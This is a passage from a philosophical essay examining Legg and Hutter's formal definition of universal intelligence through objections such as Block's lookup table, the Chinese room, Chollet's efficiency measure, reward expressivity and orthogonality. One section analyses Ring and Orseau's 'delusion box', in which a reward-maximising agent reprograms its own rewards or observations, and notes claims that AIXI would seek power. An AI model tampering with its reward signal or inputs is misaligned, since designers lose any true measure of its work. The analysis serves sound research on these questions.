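Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until we learn his method. Block argues that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for behaviour that only looks intelligent, so whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

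The process doesn't have to be human. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently from ours. He rules out only processes that are too simple, such as searching a list, and admits he can't say exactly what a richer process requires.

Universal intelligence covers actions of all kinds, so an objection limited to conversation would not apply to most of it. Block extends his argument by imagining a Martian whose eyes send its brain a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like newspaper photographs. The Martian could clearly be intelligent, but in a limited time it could receive only finitely many different series of pictures. Programmers could in principle list a response to each series and put the list in a robot.

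Aimed at Legg and Hutter's definition, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agents that would act identically throughout their lives have the same universal intelligence.
2. For a life of limited length, a lookup table could reproduce the actions of an agent that thinks.
3. An agent that only looks up its actions does not think, and so is not intelligent.
4. Universal intelligence is therefore not the same thing as intelligence.

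Legg and Hutter concede that one could raise this objection to their measure, or to any other test of outward behaviour. They call their approach "unabashedly functional". They ignore an agent's inner workings because this keeps the definition simple and general, and because what matters in practice is how well the agent works. If an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

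This is a reasonable position for an engineer, but it doesn't show that the table is intelligent. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason, not to compare how clever two people are. Legg and Hutter can measure something else, but they also claim that their formula describes what people can reasonably call intelligence. Not caring whether a system thinks or looks up its answers doesn't support that claim.

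### A table that scores almost as high as AIXI

A finite lookup table can't match a thinking agent exactly, because Legg and Hutter's agents live forever, but it can come very close. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any agent, including AIXI, some computable agent's score is as close as one likes to that agent's score. Their proof uses a table that stores the action AIXI would take after every possible history of up to $k$ steps. After that, the agent repeats one arbitrary action forever.

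The proof works because later rewards count for less. Leike and Hutter use a version of the score that discounts future rewards, and they assume that there are finitely many possible actions, observations and rewards. Two agents that act alike for the first $k$ steps have the same expected reward up to that point. Even if one of them gets full reward from then on and the other gets none, the difference between their scores is at most

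$$\left|\Upsilon(\pi_1)-\Upsilon(\pi_2)\right| \le \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_1},$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the discount weights from step $t$ onwards. If each step counts for a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, the right-hand side is simply $\gamma^k$.

With a discount factor of 0.95, a table that copies AIXI for 90 steps comes within 0.01 of the maximum score, because $0.95^n$ first falls below 0.01 at $n = 90$.

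The table would be enormous. Suppose that the agent can receive only four different percepts, where a percept is an observation together with its reward. Before the first action there is one possible history, before the second there are four, before the third sixteen, and so on up to $4^{89}$ before the ninetieth. (The table doesn't need separate entries for the agent's own past actions, because it already determines them.) The total is

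$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \cdots + 4^{89} = \frac{4^{90}-1}{3} \approx 5 \times 10^{53}$$

entries, several thousand times the number of atoms in the Earth. If we tolerate an error of 0.1, 45 steps are enough and the table shrinks to about $4 \times 10^{26}$ entries. With sixteen possible percepts and the original error of 0.01, it grows to more than $10^{107}$.

Legg and Hutter's original score has no discounting, but a large enough table still collects almost as much reward as AIXI. Total reward in each environment can't exceed 1, so the reward that AIXI can expect after step $k$, averaged over all environments, must shrink towards zero as $k$ grows. Without discounting, though, we have no simple formula for how large the table must be.

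Block used his machine as a thought experiment about other people's theories, but here such a machine scores almost at the top of the theory's own scale. During its first 90 steps the table appears to learn, because its entries give different actions after different experiences. It fails from step 91, while AIXI would carry on as well as before. This failure barely affects the score, because everything after step 90 carries less than 1% of the weight. A longer horizon would lower this table's score, but a larger table would then do just as well.

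### Does it matter that nobody could build the table?

Many people first object that such machines are impossible. Block considered this objection and estimated that his list would contain about $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, arrived at a much larger figure. He estimates that each remark has about $10^{367}$ possibilities, even if the judge uses mostly common words and types at most 500 characters at a time. An hour-long conversation with about 50 exchanges then needs more than $10^{17{,}000}$ entries.

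Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone claims that intelligence simply is the capacity to respond sensibly, one imaginable case of sensible responses without intelligence refutes the claim. An imaginary man who fits a definition of "bachelor" but is not a bachelor refutes that definition in the same way.

McDermott reports a counter-argument by the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who point out that Turing never meant to define thinking. They say he needed to claim only that any machine that passes his test in the actual world thinks, and a machine too big for the actual world is not a counterexample. McDermott agrees that Turing offered no definition but doesn't see what difference other possible worlds make.

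This defence may work for Turing, but Legg and Hutter can't easily use it, because they do offer a definition. They also couldn't exclude the table for its size without excluding AIXI, which no computer can run. And they have argued that intelligence shouldn't depend on current limits to computing. They say that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. A defender of Block's argument could likewise ask them to imagine a computer with vastly more memory.

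Legg and Hutter have a better defence if they present the formula as an explication, which doesn't have to match the everyday concept in every imaginable case. Block considered a version of this defence too. He said it would carry some weight if anyone had given a reason to expect the behavioural concept to be fruitful in science, but he thought nobody had. Legg and Hutter can at least point to the theorems about AIXI.

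No real machine could store a lookup table large enough to do well in a wide range of environments, so a real machine with a high score would need a more compact way to work out its actions. Its score would therefore be good evidence of the richer processing that Block requires. Block's argument shows that performance and intelligence are different, but it gives us little reason to suspect that an actual machine with broad abilities is a giant lookup table.

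### Who did the thinking that filled the table?

Block says that all the intelligence his machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. McDermott takes this further than Block intended. He first imagines an actor who answers the judge directly, pretending to be Aunt Bertha. Nobody would credit a computer with those answers. He then imagines a crowd of actors who each record a reply to one of the judge's possible next remarks before the judge types it. The actors could work two remarks ahead, then three, and eventually record replies for every possible conversation before the judge arrives. McDermott sees no point in this series at which the judge stops talking to the actors and starts talking to a machine. On this view, if people wrote the machine's replies, the machine only transmits them to the judge after a long delay.

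A table might have another origin, however. McDermott supposes that scientists have written a program that accurately models somebody's mind, leaving aside whether it has conscious experience. In an hour, the program can pass through only finitely many states, so another program could run through every possible input and store the replies. Programmers sometimes speed up software in a similar way, by storing results to avoid recalculating them. The table would be an "optimized" version of the original program. McDermott argues that if the original is intelligent, we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table is too.

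His argument weakens the intuition that any table must be stupid, but it doesn't show that the table thinks. Suppose the judge asks Aunt Bertha to divide 40,803 by 203. The program that models her mind would do the division. The table contains the answer, 201, and an instruction to pause for a realistic time before typing it. Its behaviour is the same, but the division happened earlier, when the other program filled in that entry. Block and McDermott disagree about whether intelligence survives this change.

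Block doesn't treat the table's origin as decisive. He says that an identical machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be equally simple. Leike and Hutter prove that the table of AIXI's actions exists as a mathematical object, but AIXI is uncomputable, so there is no general method for filling in such tables. If one appeared by accident, it would still score within 0.01 of the maximum, even though nobody had done the thinking.

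### The Chinese room

Block's objection applies only to very simple processes. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued more broadly that running a program, however sophisticated, is never enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and rules in English. He knows no Chinese and recognises the symbols only by their shapes, but the rules tell him which symbols to send out in response to those that come in. People outside regard the incoming symbols as stories and questions, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says that he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it would have nothing he lacks.

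The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises. If the right program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese. But Searle could run it without understanding Chinese. The conclusion is that no program is enough for understanding.

To apply the argument to universal intelligence, we need to link understanding to intelligence:

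1. In an environment that rewards good answers in Chinese, the room earns as much as a native speaker.
2. Nothing in the room understands Chinese.
3. A system that answers questions without understanding them is less intelligent than one that understands them.
4. Equal reward therefore doesn't guarantee equal intelligence.

Many critics reply that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the notes, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know that a given symbol means "hamburger".

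A later version of the reply is based on the observation that the answers aren't Searle's. If someone asks Searle in Chinese what he had for breakfast or how tall he is, the answer comes from the program and won't describe him. The philosopher David Cole concludes that if the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a separate mind with its own beliefs and memories. We then can't tell from Searle's failure to understand Chinese whether that mind understands it. This seems a good answer to Searle's inference, though it doesn't prove that such a mind exists.

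Block was one of the first to defend the systems reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One can therefore accept his argument against lookup tables while rejecting Searle's argument against programs in general.

Legg and Hutter say that understanding matters to them only if it affects measurable performance, and they don't try to settle who understands what in the Chinese room. They aren't sure how one would define understanding that never affects performance. If understanding does affect performance in some well-defined situation, universal intelligence already accounts for it, because the score includes performance in all such situations.

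This works well for the kind of understanding that teachers test. A student who has memorised a proof usually fails when the teacher changes the problem, and an agent that faces every computable environment will meet many such changes. But Searle stipulates that the room answers every question as well as a native speaker would. Calling his kind of understanding irrelevant because it has no measurable effect assumes that intelligence is a matter of performance, which he disputes.

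Legg and Hutter treat consciousness, emotion and free will in the same way. They don't deny that these exist, and they expect creativity, suitably defined, to affect how well an agent adapts. They add that if someone proved an upper limit on the scores of feasible machines, and humans scored above it, then humans would have some uncomputable element, "perhaps consciousness", that improved their performance. Legg and Hutter know of no such limit.

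### Adding efficiency to the definition

A natural way to exclude the lookup table is to require an intelligent system to succeed without enormous resources. David Dowe, for example, proposed that a machine taking the Turing test should also have a compressed representation of its subject. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described the task of intelligence as preventing the exponential growth of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work.

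Block objects that accepting this amendment means conceding his main claim, since a requirement about resources is a requirement about what happens inside the system. He also argues that the requirement may be too strict or too weak. If an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth altogether, humans may fail, because our brains may only postpone it for long enough to be useful. If postponing it is enough, some version of his machine might pass a short test.

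Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which makes limited resources part of the concept. A system under these limits has to act before it has considered everything relevant, and on knowledge that may turn out to be wrong. A lookup table that contains every answer doesn't have these limits, so Wang's definition excludes it, along with AIXI.

Legg and Hutter call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are unavoidable, every real agent is subject to them and the definition doesn't need to mention them. If they are avoidable, a definition that requires them would exclude extraordinarily capable machines. They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because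 its brain was smaller.

The rat is a good counterexample to measuring intelligence as performance divided by brain size. But it doesn't refute Wang, who says that intelligence is for coping with scarcity, not that a smaller brain makes a system more intelligent. Both the rat and the human have to cope with scarcity. The claim that limits are superfluous is also less convincing than it looks, because Legg and Hutter's formula ranks agents that no computer could run, so leaving out resource limits changes which agent comes top.

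In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment waits for the agent's next action, however long the agent takes to compute it. An agent that needs a billion years to choose a chess move scores the same as one that makes the same move in a second. People usually count quick thinking as a sign of intelligence, and in most real situations a late answer is as bad as a wrong one. Legg and Hutter describe getting the most intelligence from each unit of computation as a key goal of AI research, but they treat this "efficiency of intelligence" as a separate quantity.

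Keeping the two quantities separate lets us say that one system performs better while another uses fewer resources. Combining them into a single ranking is harder. Wang (2022) argues in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* that being able to compare two things doesn't mean we can measure them on one scale. Some pairs may have no definite order, and there may be no natural unit. For example, if one program solves slightly more problems and another uses a thousandth of the computing time, the everyday concept of intelligence doesn't determine how to weigh one advantage against the other.

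### Learning a lot from a little

Efficiency can also be about how much an agent needs to know or experience before it can do something well. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

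In simplified form, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Priors are the useful knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is high when a task requires solutions that neither supplies directly. Chollet measures these quantities with algorithmic information theory, the field that Kolmogorov complexity comes from. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes his measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

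Chollet treats skill as the output of intelligence, not as intelligence itself. A spider that builds a perfect web by instinct is skilled, but few people would call it intelligent. He argues that any measure of intelligence has to control for priors and experience, because a system with unlimited amounts of either could be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be almost unable to generalise.

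This is a serious criticism of universal intelligence, which doesn't separate learning from built-in knowledge. The lookup table is the extreme case, since AIXI and its 90-step table have almost the same universal intelligence. On Chollet's measure, the table gets no credit for a task whose solution is already in its entries, because there is nothing left to generalise. He can therefore exclude the table without mentioning its size. The small-brained rat is no problem for him either, because brain size doesn't appear in his formula.

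Legg and Hutter reply that their measure does test one kind of efficiency. It doesn't account for computation, but an agent that learns slowly from experience loses reward while learning, so quick learners score higher. They suggest calling quick learners "data efficient". AIXI is an impressive example. Leike and Hutter explain that it learns to predict the results of its own actions with few errors in total, much as Solomonoff induction does for sequences, though it may never learn the results of actions it doesn't try.

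AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, starts with no knowledge of any particular task, only a preference for simple explanations, and makes very good use of what it sees, so Chollet's objection doesn't show that it learns inefficiently. The objection is more damaging for agents below it, where a high score could reflect fast learning, extensive built-in knowledge or a mixture of the two. Someone who wants to know how a machine will cope with an unfamiliar problem needs to distinguish between these, and can't do so from the score alone.

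Chollet also rejects measuring intelligence without reference to humans. He argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, so researchers should compare general AI with people and give it similar starting knowledge. This makes his measure easier to apply, but it lacks the absolute scale Legg and Hutter wanted.

Efficiency may not be the whole of intelligence either. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker accepts that acquiring skills efficiently shows intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An old scientist who learns slowly but solves problems nobody else can solve seems highly intelligent, though much of that ability comes from decades of experience. Under Chollet's ratio, those decades would lower the scientist's score.

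Chollet turned his ideas into a test, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so specialised knowledge should give little advantage.

The results show how hard it is to separate skill from efficiency. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first version of the test within a set computing budget, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. It had also trained on published example puzzles, so it had more experience with the format than a person seeing it for the first time. The organisers released a harder version in March 2025, and that July they previewed a third, made up of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The 2024 scores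 don't show what the models of late 2026 can do, but they illustrate a difficulty with Chollet's approach. A test score, like universal intelligence, measures only performance. To calculate his ratio, researchers would also have to know what a system had learned before the test, which is very hard to establish for models trained on much of the internet.

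## Whether reward can stand for goals

Legg and Hutter's informal definition is about achieving goals, but their formula adds up rewards. This substitution assumes that every goal worth considering can be expressed as a pattern of rewards, which holds up fairly well. It also assumes that an agent that collects little reward must be bad at achieving goals, which is false.

### The reward hypothesis

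In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton stated a general form of the first assumption, now known as the reward hypothesis. He proposed that we can understand every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives over time. A scalar signal is a single number at each step, so considerations as different as safety, speed and cost have to share one scale.

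The hypothesis is trivially true if "goal" just means behaving in one fixed way. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for each prescribed action and −1 for any other action expresses such a goal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied richer goals in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths Bob could take. Alice can use only Markov rewards, which depend on Bob's current situation and action, and perhaps on the next situation, but not on anything earlier. They proved that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express. One example is for a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

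A smaller case, adapted from another of their examples, shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and should press a different colour in each room. Alice can attach a reward to each of the four buttons. The two acceptable policies are red then green and green then red. Together they use each button once, as do the two unacceptable policies, red in both rooms and green in both. The two pairs therefore have the same combined value, so Alice can't make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

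Such failures are common. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they found some inexpressible sets in nearly every condition they tried. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three kinds of troublesome tasks: multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does.

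None of this refutes Legg and Hutter, because their rewards may depend on the whole history. An environment can record which button the agent pressed in the last room and reward a change of colour. Their example of an agent that should alternate between "up" and "down" works this way. Abel and colleagues also proved that even if a task can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, there may be no single reward function that expresses it in all of them. That doesn't affect universal intelligence either, since each environment has its own rewards.

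### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between lotteries whose prizes are histories. They start with four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

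- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obey these axioms if and only if they match the expected value of some utility function $u$, which gives each history a number. The reward after each step can then be the change in utility, so that the rewards always add up to the utility of the history so far, with utility set to zero at the start. Each reward may depend on the whole history up to that point.

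Markov rewards need a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Suppose we add the same experience $t$ to the beginning of two possible futures. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to change by a factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, that depends only on $t$. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility function of the form

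$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$. Utility is then the reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The task with the two buttons breaks the fifth axiom. Pressing red in the first room makes green better in the second, while pressing green makes red better, and no factor between 0 and 1 can reverse a preference.

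Universal intelligence needs only the first four axioms, but even these exclude some things people call goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a reward can't represent values that are impossible to compare. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. A judge who can't rank a just verdict against a merciful one isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, a tiny improvement in either would make her prefer it.

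Goals with strict limits can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to make as many trips as possible while keeping the risk of an accident at or below 10%. Plan A gives 50 trips at a risk of 10%, and plan B gives 80 trips at 15%, so the firm chooses A. Then suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxis go out at all. Plan A now gives 25 trips on average at a risk of 5%, and plan B gives 40 at 7.5%. Both are within the limit, so the firm switches to B. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example of the same kind. Putting a price on accidents would restore a single scale and may be good advice, but it would change the firm's goal.

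Legg and Hutter also require that rewards never be negative and never total more than 1. Under these restrictions, rewards can't exactly express the goal of keeping a vase intact forever, where breaking it is equally bad at any time. The environment can't take back rewards it has already given, so it would have to withhold them all until the vase was permanently safe, which never happens. It could instead give a shrinking reward for each day the vase survives, but then an agent that broke it after a thousand days would lose almost nothing. A single punishment for breaking the vase would express the goal exactly. The definition needs only a repair to allow this, and Hutter has since helped develop a version with punishments.

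### The agent that minimises reward

If we replace every "max" in AIXI's formula with "min", we get an agent that considers the same possible environments, revises their probabilities in the same way and looks just as far ahead. But it takes the action with the lowest expected reward, so no agent has a lower universal intelligence.

In the biased version of Legg and Hutter's coin game, AIXI learns to guess "two" and wins 81% of rounds, while the minimiser learns to guess "none" and wins 1%. An agent that guesses at random wins a third. The minimiser has to discover the bias, just as AIXI does, but it scores below the random agent, which has learned nothing. Legg and Hutter seem aware of the problem, since they call the random agent the least intelligent only among agents that aren't actively trying to do badly.

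In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow rewards between −1 and 1, where negative rewards are punishments. They give every agent $\pi$ a dual, $\overline{\pi}$, which acts as $\pi$ would if it mistook rewards for punishments and vice versa. Every environment also has a mirror image, in which the signs of the rewards are reversed. An agent's total reward in any environment is the negative of its dual's total reward in the mirror image.

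This symmetry carries over to the overall score if each environment is as complex as its mirror image. Alexander and Hutter show how to construct a reference machine that guarantees this. Every program begins with a keyword that tells the machine whether to read the rewards as usual or with their signs reversed, so both versions have the same length. On such a machine,

$$\Upsilon(\overline{\pi}) = -\Upsilon(\pi).$$

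It follows that any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly zero. An agent that always repeats one action will happen to do well in some environments, but it will do equally badly in their mirror images. Despite its skill at chess, Deep Blue would also score zero on a symmetric machine, the same as an agent that acts at random. It chose its moves from the position on the board, without using a reward signal, and the environment that rewards winning at chess has the same weight as the one that punishes it.

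Alexander and Hutter suggest that one could use the absolute value of the score. They compare the minimiser to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting them all right. In Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, which they quote, Socrates similarly argues that an ignorant person who tries to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident. Alexander and Hutter regard the two versions of the score as equally valid. The ordinary score measures performance, while the absolute value measures the ability to push rewards consistently to either extreme.

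Taking the absolute value of the score gives credit to an agent that always minimises reward, but not to the many agents between pure minimisers and pure maximisers. An agent that maximised reward in half its environments, by weight, and minimised it in the rest would understand them all, but its gains and losses could cancel out. An agent that pursued some aim of its own with great ingenuity and ignored its rewards would still score zero.

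A defender can reply that reward is meant as a measuring device, not as a theory of what motivates agents. Abel and colleagues take a similar view of reward in general, treating it as a way to express a task to an agent that already maximises reward. An IQ test also works only if people try to do well, and IQ tests remain in use even though people can fail them on purpose.

This would be a good defence of a test. We don't define intelligence as a test result, so when the teenager fails, we can say that the result doesn't show her intelligence. But Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the score, so they can't say that the score fails to show it. The minimiser predicts and plans as well as AIXI but is at the opposite end of the scale, which refutes the claim that universal intelligence is the same thing as intelligence. A very high score still shows that an agent is capable, but a low score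 may show only that it has a different goal.

### The agent that controls its own reward

Legg and Hutter note that the physical universe doesn't provide rewards, so someone or something has to interpret the state of the world as good or bad for an agent. In humans this happens internally, as when we feel pain after touching something hot. They considered making reward part of the agent, but concede that their framework would become meaningless if the agent had complete control over its reward. A perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward all the time, which they compare to taking drugs.

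In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) analysed the problem by imagining a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the world. One part of each action affects the world as usual, and the other is a program for the box, which can alter any observation or reward before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that the box exists, and let $\bar{r}$ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar{r} + (1-p)$, even if we assume that the agent would earn full reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

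$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar{r}}.$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from doing its job, it will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the delusion box exists. If it expects 0.9, it may hold out until it is about 91% sure. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this a precise analogy to a 1954 experiment in which a rat pushed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its brain.

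An agent may need considerable skill to find and program the delusion box, and it does collect the reward, so the example doesn't show that the formula ranks a stupid agent highly. But the reward no longer measures the task the designer had in mind. If a chess machine can overwrite its own results, a high total isn't evidence that it plays well.

Legg and Hutter suggest a more accurate framework, in which a separate goal system observes the environment and issues the rewards. They folded this system into the environment to keep the definition simple. Ring and Orseau's other agents show that a separate goal isn't enough. One has no reward signal but has a built-in goal, which it checks against its observations and prefers to reach sooner. This agent will also use the box, because the box can supply the observations it is looking for. For example, a robot whose goal is to see a full cup of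 coffee could show itself a picture of one.

An agent that tries to predict its observations will also use the box, to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It has a reason to leave the box alone, because observations it programmed itself would teach it nothing about the outside world. Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally, with proofs only where they could give them.

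To avoid the problem, a goal has to concern the world and not just the agent's view of it. Hibbard's "model-based" utility functions are an attempt at this. The agent uses its observations to build a model of the world and judges how good the modelled world is. A robot that knows it has doctored its own camera has no reason to conclude that the cup is full. But the designer has to specify what counts as a cup in a model that the agent builds for itself, which may be difficult. The delusion box is therefore a reason to substantially change how the framework represents goals, but not a reason to stop measuring success at them.

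### Goals without a reward signal

Hutter has since worked on a version of AIXI that doesn't need rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give the agent a utility function that assigns a number to each complete history of actions and observations. They do this partly for safety. They say AIXI would arguably seek power because it maximises reward, whatever rewards its creators chose, so they want a wider class of agents whose goals a designer can specify.

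The utility function must be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make very little difference to utility. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can claim a prize once and receives $1 - 1/t$ for claiming it at step $t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

In one respect, this extends the original framework less than it seems to, because rewards that depend on the past can already express such goals when the utility function is continuous. Suppose that utility is always between 0 and 1. At each step, an environment could reward the agent with any increase in the lowest utility that its history could still end up with. If that minimum rises from 0 to 0.3, the agent receives 0.3. These rewards eventually add up to the utility of the whole history, minus any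 amount that was certain from the start. The main difference is that the agent now works out the value of its history itself and has no reward signal to seize. If its utility depends only on what it observes, however, it can still fool itself with a delusion box.

Wyeth and Hutter also make explicit a choice hidden in the usual sum of rewards. Some of the hypotheses in AIXI's mixture stop making predictions after a finite number of steps, and some researchers interpret this as a chance that the agent will die. The standard theory counts everything after that point as zero. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a cautious action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first step's reward is multiplied by one half, and this weight halves with each later step. Always acting cautiously is worth 1 and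 always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so caution is better.

They also consider an agent that treats the missing future as unknown and assumes the worst possible rewards. The lowest reward in this example is 1, so the agent counts 1 for each missing step. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy. The environment and its rewards are the same in both calculations, but the ranking of the policies changes because the agents assign different values to a history that stops.

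Wyeth and Hutter generalise AIXI, but they don't offer a new intelligence score. To build one, we would have to decide whose utility function counts. If we used the same one for every agent, an agent with the opposite goal would still come last, even if it pursued that goal well. Judging each agent by its own goal would fix this, but we would need a way to work out what that goal is. Any agent perfectly achieves the goal of doing exactly what it does, so even a stone would get a perfect score. The same reasoning makes the reward hypothesis trivially true. We could count only goals that are much simpler than the behaviour they explain, but we would then have to decide how much simpler, and how to compare success at different goals.

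### The agent with a pointless goal

Suppose an environment rewards AIXI for each grain of sand it counts. AIXI would become very good at counting sand, but it would never evaluate whether the sand was worth counting. Whether this is a defect in its intelligence depends on whether intelligence includes choosing ends as well as means.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) call the ability to find effective means to a given goal "instrumental intelligence". They use "general intelligence" for human intelligence, which they think includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. They classify Legg and Hutter's definition as instrumental, and agree with earlier writers that AIXI cannot revise its reward function. They argue that a human brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up.

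Müller and Cannon use the distinction between general and instrumental intelligence to criticise a common argument that AI threatens human survival. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The other is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but think the first is about general intelligence and the second about instrumental intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Häggström (2021) agrees that their reconstruction of the argument captures an important part of how many researchers think about the risk, but defends the argument.

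When people reflect on their goals, they are often considering means to other goals, and AIXI would do this kind of reflection well. Someone who gives up a career in law because it isn't making her happy has revised one goal in light of another. AIXI would drop any plan that it no longer expected to bring reward. It could also learn to predict how people revise their values, if this helped it get more reward. But it would never reject the pursuit of reward itself.

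Müller and Cannon are right that people sometimes seem to change even their deepest aims after thinking about them. This shows that an intelligent being can do so, but not that every sufficiently intelligent being would. An agent needs some standard to judge its final goal, and if its only standard is the goal itself, the goal may well survive reflection. Anyone who wants to show that the sand counter is making an intellectual mistake would have to argue that reason alone can show some ends to be better than others, a claim philosophers have disputed for centuries.

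Defenders reply that choosing good ends is a different virtue from intelligence. Aristotle distinguished cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set, from practical wisdom, which also requires a good goal. English speakers often make a similar distinction when they call someone brilliant but foolish. But usage varies, and so do the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected. Sternberg's is about achieving whatever a person wants, while Binet's stresses good judgement.

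The sand counter therefore doesn't refute the formula the way the minimiser does. We can call the sand counter supremely intelligent without contradiction if "intelligence" refers only to skill in choosing means. But if intelligence also includes wisdom about ends, the formula measures only part of it, and no change to the reward signal would make it measure the rest.

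## Which environments count, and why simple ones count most

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as success in "a wide range of environments", and they include every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Adding up an agent's results across infinitely many environments requires weights, just as a decathlon requires a points table to combine a long jump with a 1,500-metre time. The choice of weights can determine which of two agents scores higher.

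### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never try the same option twice do equally well on average across every possible problem of a finite kind. People call this the no-free-lunch theorem because a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

A three-round guessing game shows how this happens. In each round, a player guesses whether a light will be red or green, then sees the light and scores a point if the guess was right. Eight sequences of lights are possible. One player guesses red first and then always guesses the last colour shown. This player scores three points if the lights are red, red, red and none if they are green, red, green, and averages 1.5 points over all eight sequences. A player who always guesses that the colour will change also averages 1.5, and so does one who ignores the lights. Whatever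 colours have appeared so far, half of the sequences that fit them continue with red, so the earlier lights don't help a player predict the next one.

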